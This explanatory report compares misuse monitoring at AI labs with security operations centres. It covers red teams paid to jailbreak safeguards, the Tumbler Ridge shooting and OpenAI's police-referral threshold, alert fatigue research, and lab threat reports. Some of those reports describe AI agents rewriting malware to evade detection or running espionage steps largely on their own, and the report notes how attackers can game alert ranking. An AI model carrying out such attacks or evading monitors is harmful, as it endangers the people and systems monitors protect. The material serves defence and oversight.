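A developer can estimate E(r) by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt the team's search for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer uses that result to set the penalty. Experts adjust for methods that the testers can't legally try.

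Under the paper's method, each developer has to measure the penalty itself, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice planning serious harm needs 100 answers and can use two a day, which takes 50 days. Jailbreaking adds 20 days in total. The developer bans the novice after every 20 answers, which means four bans before the last answer. Suppose also that half of the people still working on such a plan give up every 30 days.

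| Situation | Time needed | People who last that long, out of 1,000 who start |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 days | 315 |
| Jailbreaking needed, no bans | 70 days | 198 |
| Bans that cost an hour each | 70 days and 4 hours | 198 |
| Bans that cost six days each | 94 days | 114 |

The six-day bans stop 42% of the people whom jailbreaking alone would not have stopped, while the one-hour bans stop almost nobody. The delay therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open the next account, so the hypothetical developer in the paper requires a verified identity, such as an account with login.gov, the American government's sign-in service. Requiring this of every chatbot user would be a heavy burden on the great majority who do no harm.

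The estimate assumes that time is the only obstacle and that the misuser keeps asking the same model the same questions. It doesn't cover someone who switches to another lab's model after the first ban. The paper acknowledges that the estimate also works badly for harms that need only a few answers. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting the user caught, someone who needs 50 requests has a 92% chance of being caught, while someone who needs three has a 14% chance.

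Some violence hardly depends on the model's help. A person who has a gun and wants to shoot people doesn't need the model's answers, so closing the account may not delay an attack. The lab then has to consider telling someone who can act outside the chat.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had been discussing gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. About a dozen employees reportedly debated the case. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

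On February 10, 2026, about eight months later, the 18-year-old user shot her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account, relying on reporting by The Guardian.

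OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on February 26. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She also said the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

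The letter also said that OpenAI had worked over the previous several months with experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement to refine its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will treat the risk as serious. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if discovered today. She promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

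If OpenAI had started loosening its criteria months earlier, some of the changes probably came before the killings. A SOC that writes a better detection rule will often run it over its old logs. OpenAI could similarly have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, if it still had the conversations. O'Leary doesn't mention any such search in the letter.

The families, witnesses and government have since gone to court. Around the start of September 2026, 30 new plaintiffs, including survivors of the shooting, brought the number of claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian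 Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. It seeks damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, it alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

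O'Leary's account and the province's allegation could both be true, since a leader can overrule staff by deciding that a case doesn't meet the threshold. If the allegation is true, the case is partly about authority. With a good playbook, the factory's analyst knows in advance who can forbid a shutdown and on what grounds. EconoTimes reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was sending its Safety Advisory Group internal disagreements about whether to disclose safety incidents publicly. Disagreements about police referrals need a similar route at least as much, and it needs to be faster.

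### Whether the threshold was wrong

OpenAI's threshold for referral may have been too high. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it says that it would now refer the account.

The word "imminent" seems to have been a large part of the problem. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, since it came eight months later, but that makes the criterion look worse. Imminence is a test of urgency, and a threat can be severe and credible without being urgent. With eight months, the police or a doctor might have had time for a less drastic response than forcing entry. The revised criteria, as O'Leary describes them, still refer to a potential risk of imminent violence, so their effect depends heavily on how loosely reviewers now interpret the word.

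An obvious objection is that this is hindsight. Anyone who reads the June conversations today knows what happened later, so every remark about guns looks like a warning. To reviewers in 2025, the file may have looked like many others from users who were angry, lonely or writing a novel.

That reply is weaker here than usual if the allegation about the safety team is correct, because the team made its recommendation before anyone was hurt. But one correct recommendation proves little by itself. If the same people had also recommended calling the police about 500 users who never harmed anyone, their warning would be much less impressive than if they had done so about five. OpenAI could test this by mixing the June file with a few hundred similar ones, removing the outcomes, and asking reviewers who don't recognize the case which users they would refer to the police.

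People outside the company can't run that test. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the conversations. The dates of those conversations matter as much as their content. According to *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), the shooter is said to have used ChatGPT for tactical advice before the attack. If she got that advice before the June ban, the decision not to call the police is hard to defend. If she got it later through the second account, the failure to keep her off the service was at least as serious.

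A referral might also have achieved nothing, because the police could have visited in the summer of 2025 and found no grounds to act. But they might equally have had records that made the conversations more alarming, such as earlier calls to the same address or a gun in the house. The lab has only the chat, so the chance that the police know more is a strong reason to refer a doubtful case.

### How many police visits a lower threshold would cause

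The other reading is that no threshold could have worked, because any rule loose enough to include this account would have sent the police to thousands of harmless people. This reading has some support, since very few of the people who write violent things to a chatbot go on to attack anyone.

Suppose a lab bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and ten of them belong to people who will try to kill someone within the year.

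| Rule for referral | Accounts referred | Future attackers | Other people | Other people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has stated a target, a means and a time | 100 | 3 | 97 | 32 |
| Reviewers are seriously worried, even without those details | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 | 249 |
| Any ban for violence | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 999 |

The middle rule refers five more attackers to the police than the strictest rule does, but also 1,895 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 379 for each additional attacker. If the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, that becomes 758 for each additional attack prevented.

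Whether that is too many depends on what the police do with a referral. Many people would accept 758 phone calls or quiet checks of gun records to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 758 visits by armed officers, some of which could end in someone's death. Some of the other contacts would still be worthwhile, because a person who will never attack a school may be suicidal or a danger to their family. The police and the lab can also agree on a milder first step, an option the second reading leaves out by assuming that only the threshold can change.

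The reported debate is also evidence against the strongest form of this reading. If about a dozen employees discussed one account, it must have stood out, because no company could give thousands of similar accounts that much attention. A rule to refer every case that left a group of reviewers seriously divided might therefore add only a modest number of referrals, though it would miss attackers whose conversations never worried anyone.

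The claim that no threshold could have worked is therefore too strong. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would probably have reported this account to the police, with tolerable downsides, though nobody can say whether the children would be alive. Deciding how far to lower it for every other user is harder, and OpenAI needs numbers to do that. O'Leary's letter commits the company to more transparency about its reports to the police but doesn't say how many it makes. Even a yearly total, with the share that led the police to act, would show whether OpenAI was referring ten or a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one under the new criteria.

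### Privacy and the right to appeal

A referral gives a user's private writing to the police, who can arrest the user. Kitson describes the dispute as one between a duty to report threats and a duty to protect users' confidentiality. The two duties don't always conflict, because confidentiality can also help a lab notice threats. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a frightened teenager who believes that any dark remark will bring the police may stop confiding in one. The chatbot then has no reason to suggest a helpline, and the lab sees no warning. O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would do more to direct distressed users to local help, which intrudes on their privacy far less than a referral and suits many more of the people a classifier flags.

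The lab can also limit what it sends the police. They need the passages that caused the alarm, enough of the surrounding conversation to show whether the user was writing fiction, and an honest statement of how sure the reviewers are. They rarely need a year of the user's chats about school, illness and relationships.

Banned users can appeal, as hundreds of thousands of Anthropic's users did in the first half of 2026, and the lab can restore their accounts. A referral to the police is much harder to appeal, because the person may not know about it until an officer visits and may never learn what the lab wrote. The lab also can't undo the visit, or any harm to the person's reputation if neighbors saw it.

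Most of the protection therefore has to come before the lab contacts the police. A second reviewer could judge the case without seeing the first one's recommendation, as long as this takes only minutes when someone may be in danger. Afterwards the lab could tell the user what it reported and why, unless that would put somebody at risk or interfere with an investigation. If the user then shows that the threatening passage was a scene from a play, the lab should reopen the account and tell the police, because otherwise the mistaken report may still be on file the next time an officer looks up the user's name.

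## Alert fatigue among reviewers

A playbook helps only if the reviewer is still paying attention when a serious alert arrives. Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and accuracy when they see too many alerts, most of them false. An analyst who carefully checked a strange login at nine in the morning may close the same kind of alert at four in the afternoon after only a glance.

People often use the term for three neighboring problems as well, though each needs a different remedy.

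| Problem | What happens | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Reviewers become less careful | An analyst stops looking up addresses late in the shift | Breaks, fewer false alarms |
| Overload | More alerts arrive than the team has hours to read | 400 alerts come in and the team can read 300 | More staff, fewer alerts |
| Burnout | Work leaves a person exhausted for months | An analyst dreads every shift and looks for another job | A different job design |
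| Rational neglect | Reviewers ignore a detector that is nearly always wrong | Nobody opens alerts from one notorious rule | A better detector |

Rational neglect means ignoring alerts because reviewing them costs more than it saves, regardless of how tired the analyst is. Suppose a review costs $5 of an analyst's time and catching a real intrusion saves $20,000. If 1 in 10,000 of a rule's alerts is real, a review saves $2 on average, and the analyst would be right to skip them all. Reviewing is worth the cost only if at least 1 in 4,000 alerts is real.

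Rested people also miss things because those things are rare. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues describe this as the prevalence effect in *Characterizing Human Performance*. In visual searches, people are more likely to overlook a target when targets are rare, apparently because they have learned to expect nothing.

### What SOC staff report

Papers on automated investigation, such as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), cite a survey of alert fatigue research that Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. Moosmann and colleagues cite it for the claim that large numbers of false alarms make SOC staff less efficient. The claim is plausible, but the survey's reliability depends on the studies it reviews, and much of the research on SOC staff relies on self-reports.

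Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied burnout through anthropological fieldwork in SOCs. Their 2015 model, which Microsoft uses in its advice to security managers, links skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. An analyst who is not allowed to depart from a procedure gets little practice at solving new problems and learns less, so her manager has less reason to trust her with harder work. A summary of the fieldwork, *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, attributes burnout to the mismanagement of human capital. On this account, a SOC could halve its false alarms and its analysts could still burn out if the remaining work taught them nothing.

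*Human Performance in Security Operations* (Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, 2025) reports a survey of 19 people involved in security operations, about a third of whom had high personal or work-related burnout. But 18 of the 19 were chief information security officers, the executives in charge of a company's security, and only 5 to 11 people answered each burnout question, so the results are weak evidence about first-tier analysts. The paper also cites a 2023 study that found more burnout among Australian cybersecurity workers than among healthcare workers, and a 2024 study of 35 incident responders that identified workload as a major cause. Burnout in the profession therefore looks real, but it is unknown whether it makes a SOC miss attacks because, as Thimmaraju and colleagues point out, no public dataset links the well-being of SOC staff to their performance.

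For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue, a puzzling result that Alahmadi and colleagues later investigated. A more common complaint was that they couldn't see everything on their own networks.

The analysts and managers also disagreed about automation and performance metrics. Seven of the nine managers who discussed automation wanted more of it, compared with a third of the analysts. Half of the analysts thought their SOC's metrics were poor, but only a tenth of the managers did. One analyst complained that managers count events without subtracting the false positives, which makes the SOC seem to be improving.

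That disagreement matters for fatigue because a manager who tracks tickets per analyst and time to closure will mistake a tired analyst who closes everything quickly for a productive one. The interviews may also understate the problem, because some managers chose which of their analysts took part and were perhaps unlikely to pick exhausted ones.

### Experiments on accuracy

Layman and Roden (2023) noted in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* that researchers had often claimed, without testing it, that false alarms hurt analysts' performance. They recruited 52 volunteers at an American university, some of them students, and asked them to decide whether to escalate each of 50 simulated login alerts. For one group, 25 of the alerts were false, and for the other, 43 were.

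| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% follows from the mix of alerts. Someone who escalates 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones would escalate 20 real and 5 false alerts in the first group, so 80% of their escalations would be correct. In the second group, the same person would escalate about 5.6 real alerts and 8.6 false ones, and only 39% would be correct. The volunteers in the second group were therefore not much worse at telling real alerts from false ones.

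These participants took 40% longer. Layman and Roden suggest that the participants may have seen too few real alerts to learn what one looks like. They showed no sign of neglect. One reported escalating many more alerts than the few that seemed certain to need it, so that no threat would go unnoticed. But the session lasted only about an hour, so it can't show how people behave in the seventh hour of a shift or the second year of the job.

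Layman and Roden discuss two earlier experiments that are more worrying for a misuse team. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people got worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, and the effect appeared when 99% of alarms were false. In the illustrative lab, 99% of the first check's alerts are false, so its reviewers would face the same rate. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real, then tested both on the same new set. The first group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. New reviewers should therefore probably practice on old cases with plenty of real misuse before they start on the live queue.

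### Surveys from companies that sell a remedy

Much of the popular evidence on alert fatigue comes from opinion surveys that security vendors ran or sponsored. Barracuda's *Security analyst burnout should be top of mind on Labor Day* (2019) draws on a survey of 50 analysts by CriticalStart, which sells managed security services. *Common and Best Practices for Security Operations Centers* (Crowley and Pescatore, 2019), written for the security training organization SANS, reports on a survey sponsored by eight companies. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* combines figures from two industry reports. In one, 73% of security teams called false positives their main detection challenge, and in the other, 46% of all alerts were false positives.

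The survey answers don't show that false positives made any team miss an attack, though respondents may well be right that false positives are their biggest challenge. The 46% is also hard to interpret. Successful attacks caused 0.01% of alerts at the Illinois center, so the other 54% in the industry report can hardly all be attacks and may include failed attempts and benign triggers.

Surveys of this kind are decent evidence that analysts feel overwhelmed, but they can't separate fatigue from overload or show how much either one reduces accuracy. A vendor that claims its product fixes both has little reason to find out. There is much less measured evidence, and nobody seems to have tracked how working analysts' accuracy changes over full shifts.

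### The Target breach

Articles on alert fatigue need an example, and the theft of customer data from Target, an American retail chain, is a natural choice. In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press reports and outside experts, gives this sequence:

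- **November 12:** The thieves first entered Target's network.
- **About November 28:** Antivirus software flagged malicious behavior on a server.
- **November 30:** The thieves installed a program on that server to move the stolen data out. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert.
- **December 2 and 3:** The thieves updated the program, setting off more alerts, and the data began to leave.
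- **December 12:** The Department of Justice told Target about the breach.

FireEye's system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. The team in Bangalore noticed the November 30 alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, according to the Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014). In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, a Target spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the activity and decided "that it did not warrant immediate follow up."

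Fatigue is only one possible reason for that decision. The Senate Commerce Committee staff raised the possibility that employees took the alert for a false positive because the system was raising alarms often. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary," gave almost no information, so even a rested analyst might have underrated it. If most alerts with that name had been false, ignoring this one was closer to a rational choice than to fatigue. The first reviewers, in Bangalore, did what first-tier analysts should do, which is some evidence against the idea that staff were too numb to notice the alert.

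The public accounts lack the information needed to decide between these explanations: how many such alerts Minneapolis received that week, how many were real, and how long anyone spent on this one. The case does show that a company can lose a great deal when someone with authority closes the wrong alert, even if detection and escalation both worked.

### How SOCs manage noisy rules

The most direct remedy is to fix the rules that cause the noise. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people at nine organizations who write or manage rules for detecting network attacks. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many of those were false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response and had to deal with the consequences.

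False alarms fill the queue every morning, but missed attacks produce no alerts to count. Staff at one security company test new rules on traffic from several of their biggest customers. If a rule triggers no alerts, they assume it is probably well written, although a rule that looked for the wrong thing could also trigger none.

Some rules are noisy enough to justify switching them off. A supplier once sent the same company a rule that treated any use of an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious. Many customers still used the protocol for ordinary work, so the rule flooded the SOC with alerts. But switching off a rule also discards its correct alerts. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could eliminate every false positive only by missing some real attacks. Teams that buy their rules can often only switch a noisy one off, because the supplier's next update undoes any edits.

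In an earlier study, Vermeer and van Eeten found that analysts considered only 1.2% of alerts worth a closer look, yet most rules were never modified and few were deleted. Many SOCs could probably tune their rules more than they do. Adding an exception to a rule is usually safer than switching the rule off, though the exception for the Amsterdam VPN exit would also suppress alerts about an intruder who rented the same VPN. A team can limit the risk by giving every exception an expiry date, and by letting disabled rules run silently and checking a sample of what they would have flagged.

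### Other remedies and their risks

Grouping duplicate alerts saves the most work when one cause sets off hundreds of them. But an analyst may recognize the first ten, close the whole group and miss the one that was different. Groups should therefore split when something important changes, such as the user or the destination.

Ranking leaves every alert in the queue but puts the likeliest ones first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts on five features:

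1. the severity the rule's author had assigned;
2. how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine or account;
3. how many different rules had fired there;
4. how rare the alert was;
5. how irregular its timing was.

They tested this on eight datasets, one from a company's network and the rest from simulated ones. The average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone and 0.5 for a random order.

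That is a large gain from simple rules, but no analysts took part, so the study measured the order of the queue rather than analysts' fatigue. An attacker can also learn the assumptions behind the ranking. Someone who steals a few files at the same hour every night will start to look like a scheduled backup. At a lab, a fraud ring that sends similar requests every day would get low scores for rarity and irregular timing, even as the harm grew.

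Rotating staff gives people a rest from repetitive or upsetting work, but it does not prevent rational neglect, because the next analyst will soon learn which rule is always wrong. Rotation also loses local knowledge. In an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), which Layman and Roden summarize, knowing the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. A lab that moved its reviewers from fraud to biology every month would lose the people who recognize a familiar scam. Moving them between the queue and related work, such as writing rules or helping with an investigation, would preserve more of what they know.

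Sundaramurthy's model implies that analysts should have a say in the detection rules, since they deal with the unhelpful alerts. Vermeer and colleagues recommend explicit feedback from detection to the people who develop rules. But analysts may change rules just to get fewer alerts on their shifts. One analyst told Vermeer and colleagues that his team would turn off a rule that went haywire and kept them awake. Requiring a second person to approve each change, preferably someone who deals with missed attacks, would help guard against this.

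Automation helps most with overload, since software can run lookups continuously. But models allowed to close alerts sometimes close real attacks, and new tools also create work. At one organization in *Alert Alchemy*, a new SIEM tool meant to reduce the workload overloaded the analysts, who didn't know how to use it.

Any of these remedies could seem to work only because the queue got shorter. A team can test for fatigue by planting known cases among the live alerts at random times and comparing the share its reviewers catch early and late in a shift. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it needs roughly 200 planted cases for each period. Twenty reviewers who each got one early and one late case per shift would supply that in ten working days. Planting cases also means reviewers see apparent misuse more often, which may weaken the prevalence effect.

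### Reviewers at a lab

A SOC analyst mostly reads addresses, file names and log entries, while a reviewer on a misuse team may read a plan to kill a classmate, a suicidal teenager's messages or a sexual story about a child. The closest comparison is social media content moderation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, whether or not they were ill. In Kenya, more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta, which owns Facebook, and a contractor were diagnosed with PTSD.

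Both numbers show that the harm can be serious and can affect many people, but neither gives the rate of illness among moderators, because people who sue are more likely than others to be ill. Much of a misuse team's material is text, which may be easier to bear than video but can also do damage. A Kenyan worker who labeled violent and sexual passages for OpenAI through a contractor told *Time* magazine in 2023 that one of them had left him with recurring visions.

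This complicates the usual advice to remove false alarms. When the illustrative lab adds its second check, the share of alerts that are real rises from 0.9% to 46%. A reviewer who reads 96 alerts in a shift would then see about 44 real cases of misuse instead of one. Reviewers would probably be more accurate because real cases are no longer rare, but the work could be very hard on someone assigned to review child abuse or threats of violence. A lab that improves its filters for those subjects should also shorten the shifts and let reviewers change subjects without giving a reason. Software can also blur images and show only the passages a reviewer needs.

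Mistakes also harm different people in the two settings. When a SOC analyst closes a real alert, the victim is usually the analyst's employer, which has a strong incentive to find out why. When a lab's reviewer does the same, the victim may be a pensioner who has never used the model and will never learn that anyone flagged the conversation. A wrongly banned customer can appeal, so the lab hears about wrong bans far more often than wrong closures. Managers who learn only from complaints will therefore tend to correct wrong bans, while a tired reviewer who closes every alert will cause few complaints.

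It is unknown whether reviewers at labs are fatigued, because the labs publish almost nothing about how many people review flagged activity, how much each reads in a shift or how often they are wrong. This lack of data is not evidence of fatigue. In the best-known case, Tumbler Ridge, reviewers noticed the account and about a dozen employees reportedly debated it, so inattention was not the problem there.

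### When the customer gets the alerts

Anthropic's newer system moves some of this load to the customer's own security team, and OpenAI's system would do the same. Vermeer and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with rules that SOCs buy. The supplier writes the rules to cover as many threats as possible, and the buyer has to read the false alarms or find and disable the rules that cause them. A lab has a similar incentive to flag broadly, because it will get the blame if its monitor misses a serious attack, but it doesn't pay the bank's analysts to read the false alarms.

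Those analysts may have no time to spare. One person in *Alert Alchemy* said his organization's analysts could process about 300 alerts a day, almost the same number they received. If a lab sent such a team 15 more alerts a day, and each took as long as the others, after a month the team would be 450 alerts behind or would have dropped 450 others. A misuse case probably takes longer than an ordinary alert, because someone has to read a conversation and ask a colleague what it was for.

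Reviewing a flagged conversation is harder if an outside firm runs the customer's SOC. A manager at one such firm told Kokulu and colleagues that clients had sent it alerts from devices it had never agreed to monitor. An outside firm's contract may not cover conversations with Claude either, and a customer such as a law firm may not want outsiders to read them. The outside analysts would then have to pass the case back to the client and wait.

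Honest customers are still often the best people to judge these cases, so labs should send them fewer and better ones. Most of the SOCs that Vermeer and colleagues studied spend several weeks learning what is normal on a new client's network before they start active monitoring. A lab could do the same, then use each customer's verdicts to adjust the monitor and report the share of cases that customer confirmed. It should be careful with customers who mark everything harmless, because a busy team might do that to clear its queue, and a dishonest one might do it to stop the monitor from flagging its activity.

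If the first 20 cases a lab sends to a bank are all false alarms, the bank's analysts will reasonably start to skim. The lab will receive the same "harmless" verdict whether or not they read the conversation. With the bank's consent, the lab could occasionally include a planted case to check whether the analysts are still reading.

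## Learning from past cases and sharing the results

A closed case is still useful to a SOC, because an engineer can turn it into a rule that catches the next intruder sooner. Security staff call this work detection engineering. After the break-in at the bookkeeper's company, the engineer might go through these steps:

1. Write down everything the intruder did, in order.
2. Pick an action that other intruders would probably repeat and that employees rarely take.
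3. Write a rule for it and run the rule over old logs, to count the false alarms and look for earlier victims.
4. Ask a colleague to imitate the intruder and check that the rule fires.
5. Switch the rule on, and revise or retire it if its alerts prove useless.

The second step would produce the rule about mailboxes that start forwarding invoices. Blocking the Singapore address would have been quicker, but the intruder could have rented another one in minutes.

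### Indicators and methods

The Singapore address is an indicator, a specific trace of an attacker. Other indicators include web domains and file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Forwarding invoices to forge them is a method, which an attacker can repeat with new addresses and files.

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked such evidence by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders detect and block it. He called the ranking the pyramid of pain. The table lists the pyramid's levels from bottom to top, with a rough counterpart at an AI lab for each.

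| Level | In a company's network | At a lab |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | The code for one copy of a malicious program | The exact wording of a prompt |
| Network addresses | The Singapore address | The VPN exit a user connects through |
| Domain names | A fake bank's website | An account's email address or phone number |
| Traces | An odd file name that a program leaves behind | Requests for batches of exactly 50 posts |
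| Tools | The program that steals passwords | The script that sends the prompts |
| Methods | Forwarding invoices in order to forge them | Passing off one office's posts as the views of strangers |

Changing a single byte is enough to give a file a new fingerprint, but it is much harder for a forger who can no longer read other people's invoices to find another way to learn who owes money to whom.

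Labs face the same problem with accounts. According to Anthropic, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The person's software always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic expected the person to return after the bans, so it built detections around the operation's behavior. A fixed batch size is a better clue than an email address, though the person could change it with one edit to the script.

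AI also makes the lower levels of the pyramid less useful to defenders. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognized it. Recovering from a blocked tool used to take an attacker days or weeks of work, and this group had automated much of that work.

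Rules about methods last longer than rules about indicators, but they usually raise more false alarms. Penetration testers use the same methods as intruders, and some employees forward invoices to an accountant for good reasons. A SOC therefore needs both kinds of rule, because indicators catch the same attacker this week with few mistakes and methods may catch a different attacker next year.

### MITRE ATT&CK and 832 banned accounts

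SOCs can compare attackers' methods only if they use the same names for them. Most use ATT&CK, a public list maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Each technique has an ID that is the same everywhere. For example, T1114.003 is a mailbox setting that forwards messages to an intruder.

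Anthropic has applied the list to its own bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and later scored for risk. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The study left out hacking-related bans that lacked enough detail to match to ATT&CK. For each account, Anthropic summarized the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and looked up their ATT&CK numbers.

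| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defenses in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defenses | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to move around a network they had already entered. Early bans could explain part of the difference, since someone banned while writing malware can't use that account for the later stages.

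The 54 accounts that moved between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues consider such movement the strongest marker of a dangerous user. But it is also among the activities they weight most heavily in the score, which may explain some of the gap.

The score adds the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the risk zero. Suppose a known criminal has built working malware with Claude but has no known victims, and the three parts are 0.8, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying them gives 0, while adding them with equal weights gives 1.7 out of 3, or 57 out of 100. Adding makes sense because a lab wants to notice this person before there is a victim. The score measures how worried the lab should be and doesn't predict whether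 an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that misuse is becoming more dangerous, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their sample can't separate more dangerous misuse from better detection, because it depends on what investigators noticed and documented.

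Counting the techniques in each case was a poor way to find the most dangerous users. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the count accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The espionage campaign in which Claude Code did most of the work got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

An AI agent linked the techniques together, which set that campaign apart. An analyst can use ATT&CK to record that someone scanned a network and stole a password, but it has no entry for an agent that carried out both steps and then decided by itself where to go next. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE. Even an expanded ATT&CK would be little help with romance scams or weapons work, because it is a list of attacks on computer systems.

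As a result, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and activation probes to catch techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing signals for behavior that ATT&CK doesn't describe, such as long sequences of steps without human involvement and the use of hacking tools connected directly to the model. The engineer in Leeds follows the same cycle, but Guru and colleagues don't report the equivalent of steps 3 and 4. They don't say how many past cases the new detectors would have caught or how many lawful testers they flag.

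### What the threat reports contain

Labs also publish individual cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm. It gives each group a code and describes who was probably behind it, what they used Claude for and what Anthropic did about it. Many cases end with a list of indicators. For influence operations, Anthropic also estimates reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Kenyan campaign that never spread beyond its own circle of accounts is in Category One, while Russian propaganda on a radio station in Bangui is in Category Four.

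CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* highlights a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to copy Claude. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers two scams, an attempt to approach American officials and policy analysts, and four influence operations. In one of the scams, people probably based in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated how much money each victim could still lose. Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this because its main source was the scammers.

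OpenAI could check more in its October report, which covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian one used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian one ran a fake research center whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Operatives had used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and OpenAI compared the claims in those reports with what it could find publicly. It concluded that stories placed in established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

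### One network from its first accounts to its ban

The case of the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites is one of the few with enough dates to follow from beginning to end. The agency registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the fake social media accounts that promoted the sites date from June and July.

On September 11, 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the Congo-Rwanda conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination that day. Its investigators, who were already studying influence operations in the region, found that the sites shared hosting and a single deployment, which let them trace the supposedly independent newsrooms to one Claude account.

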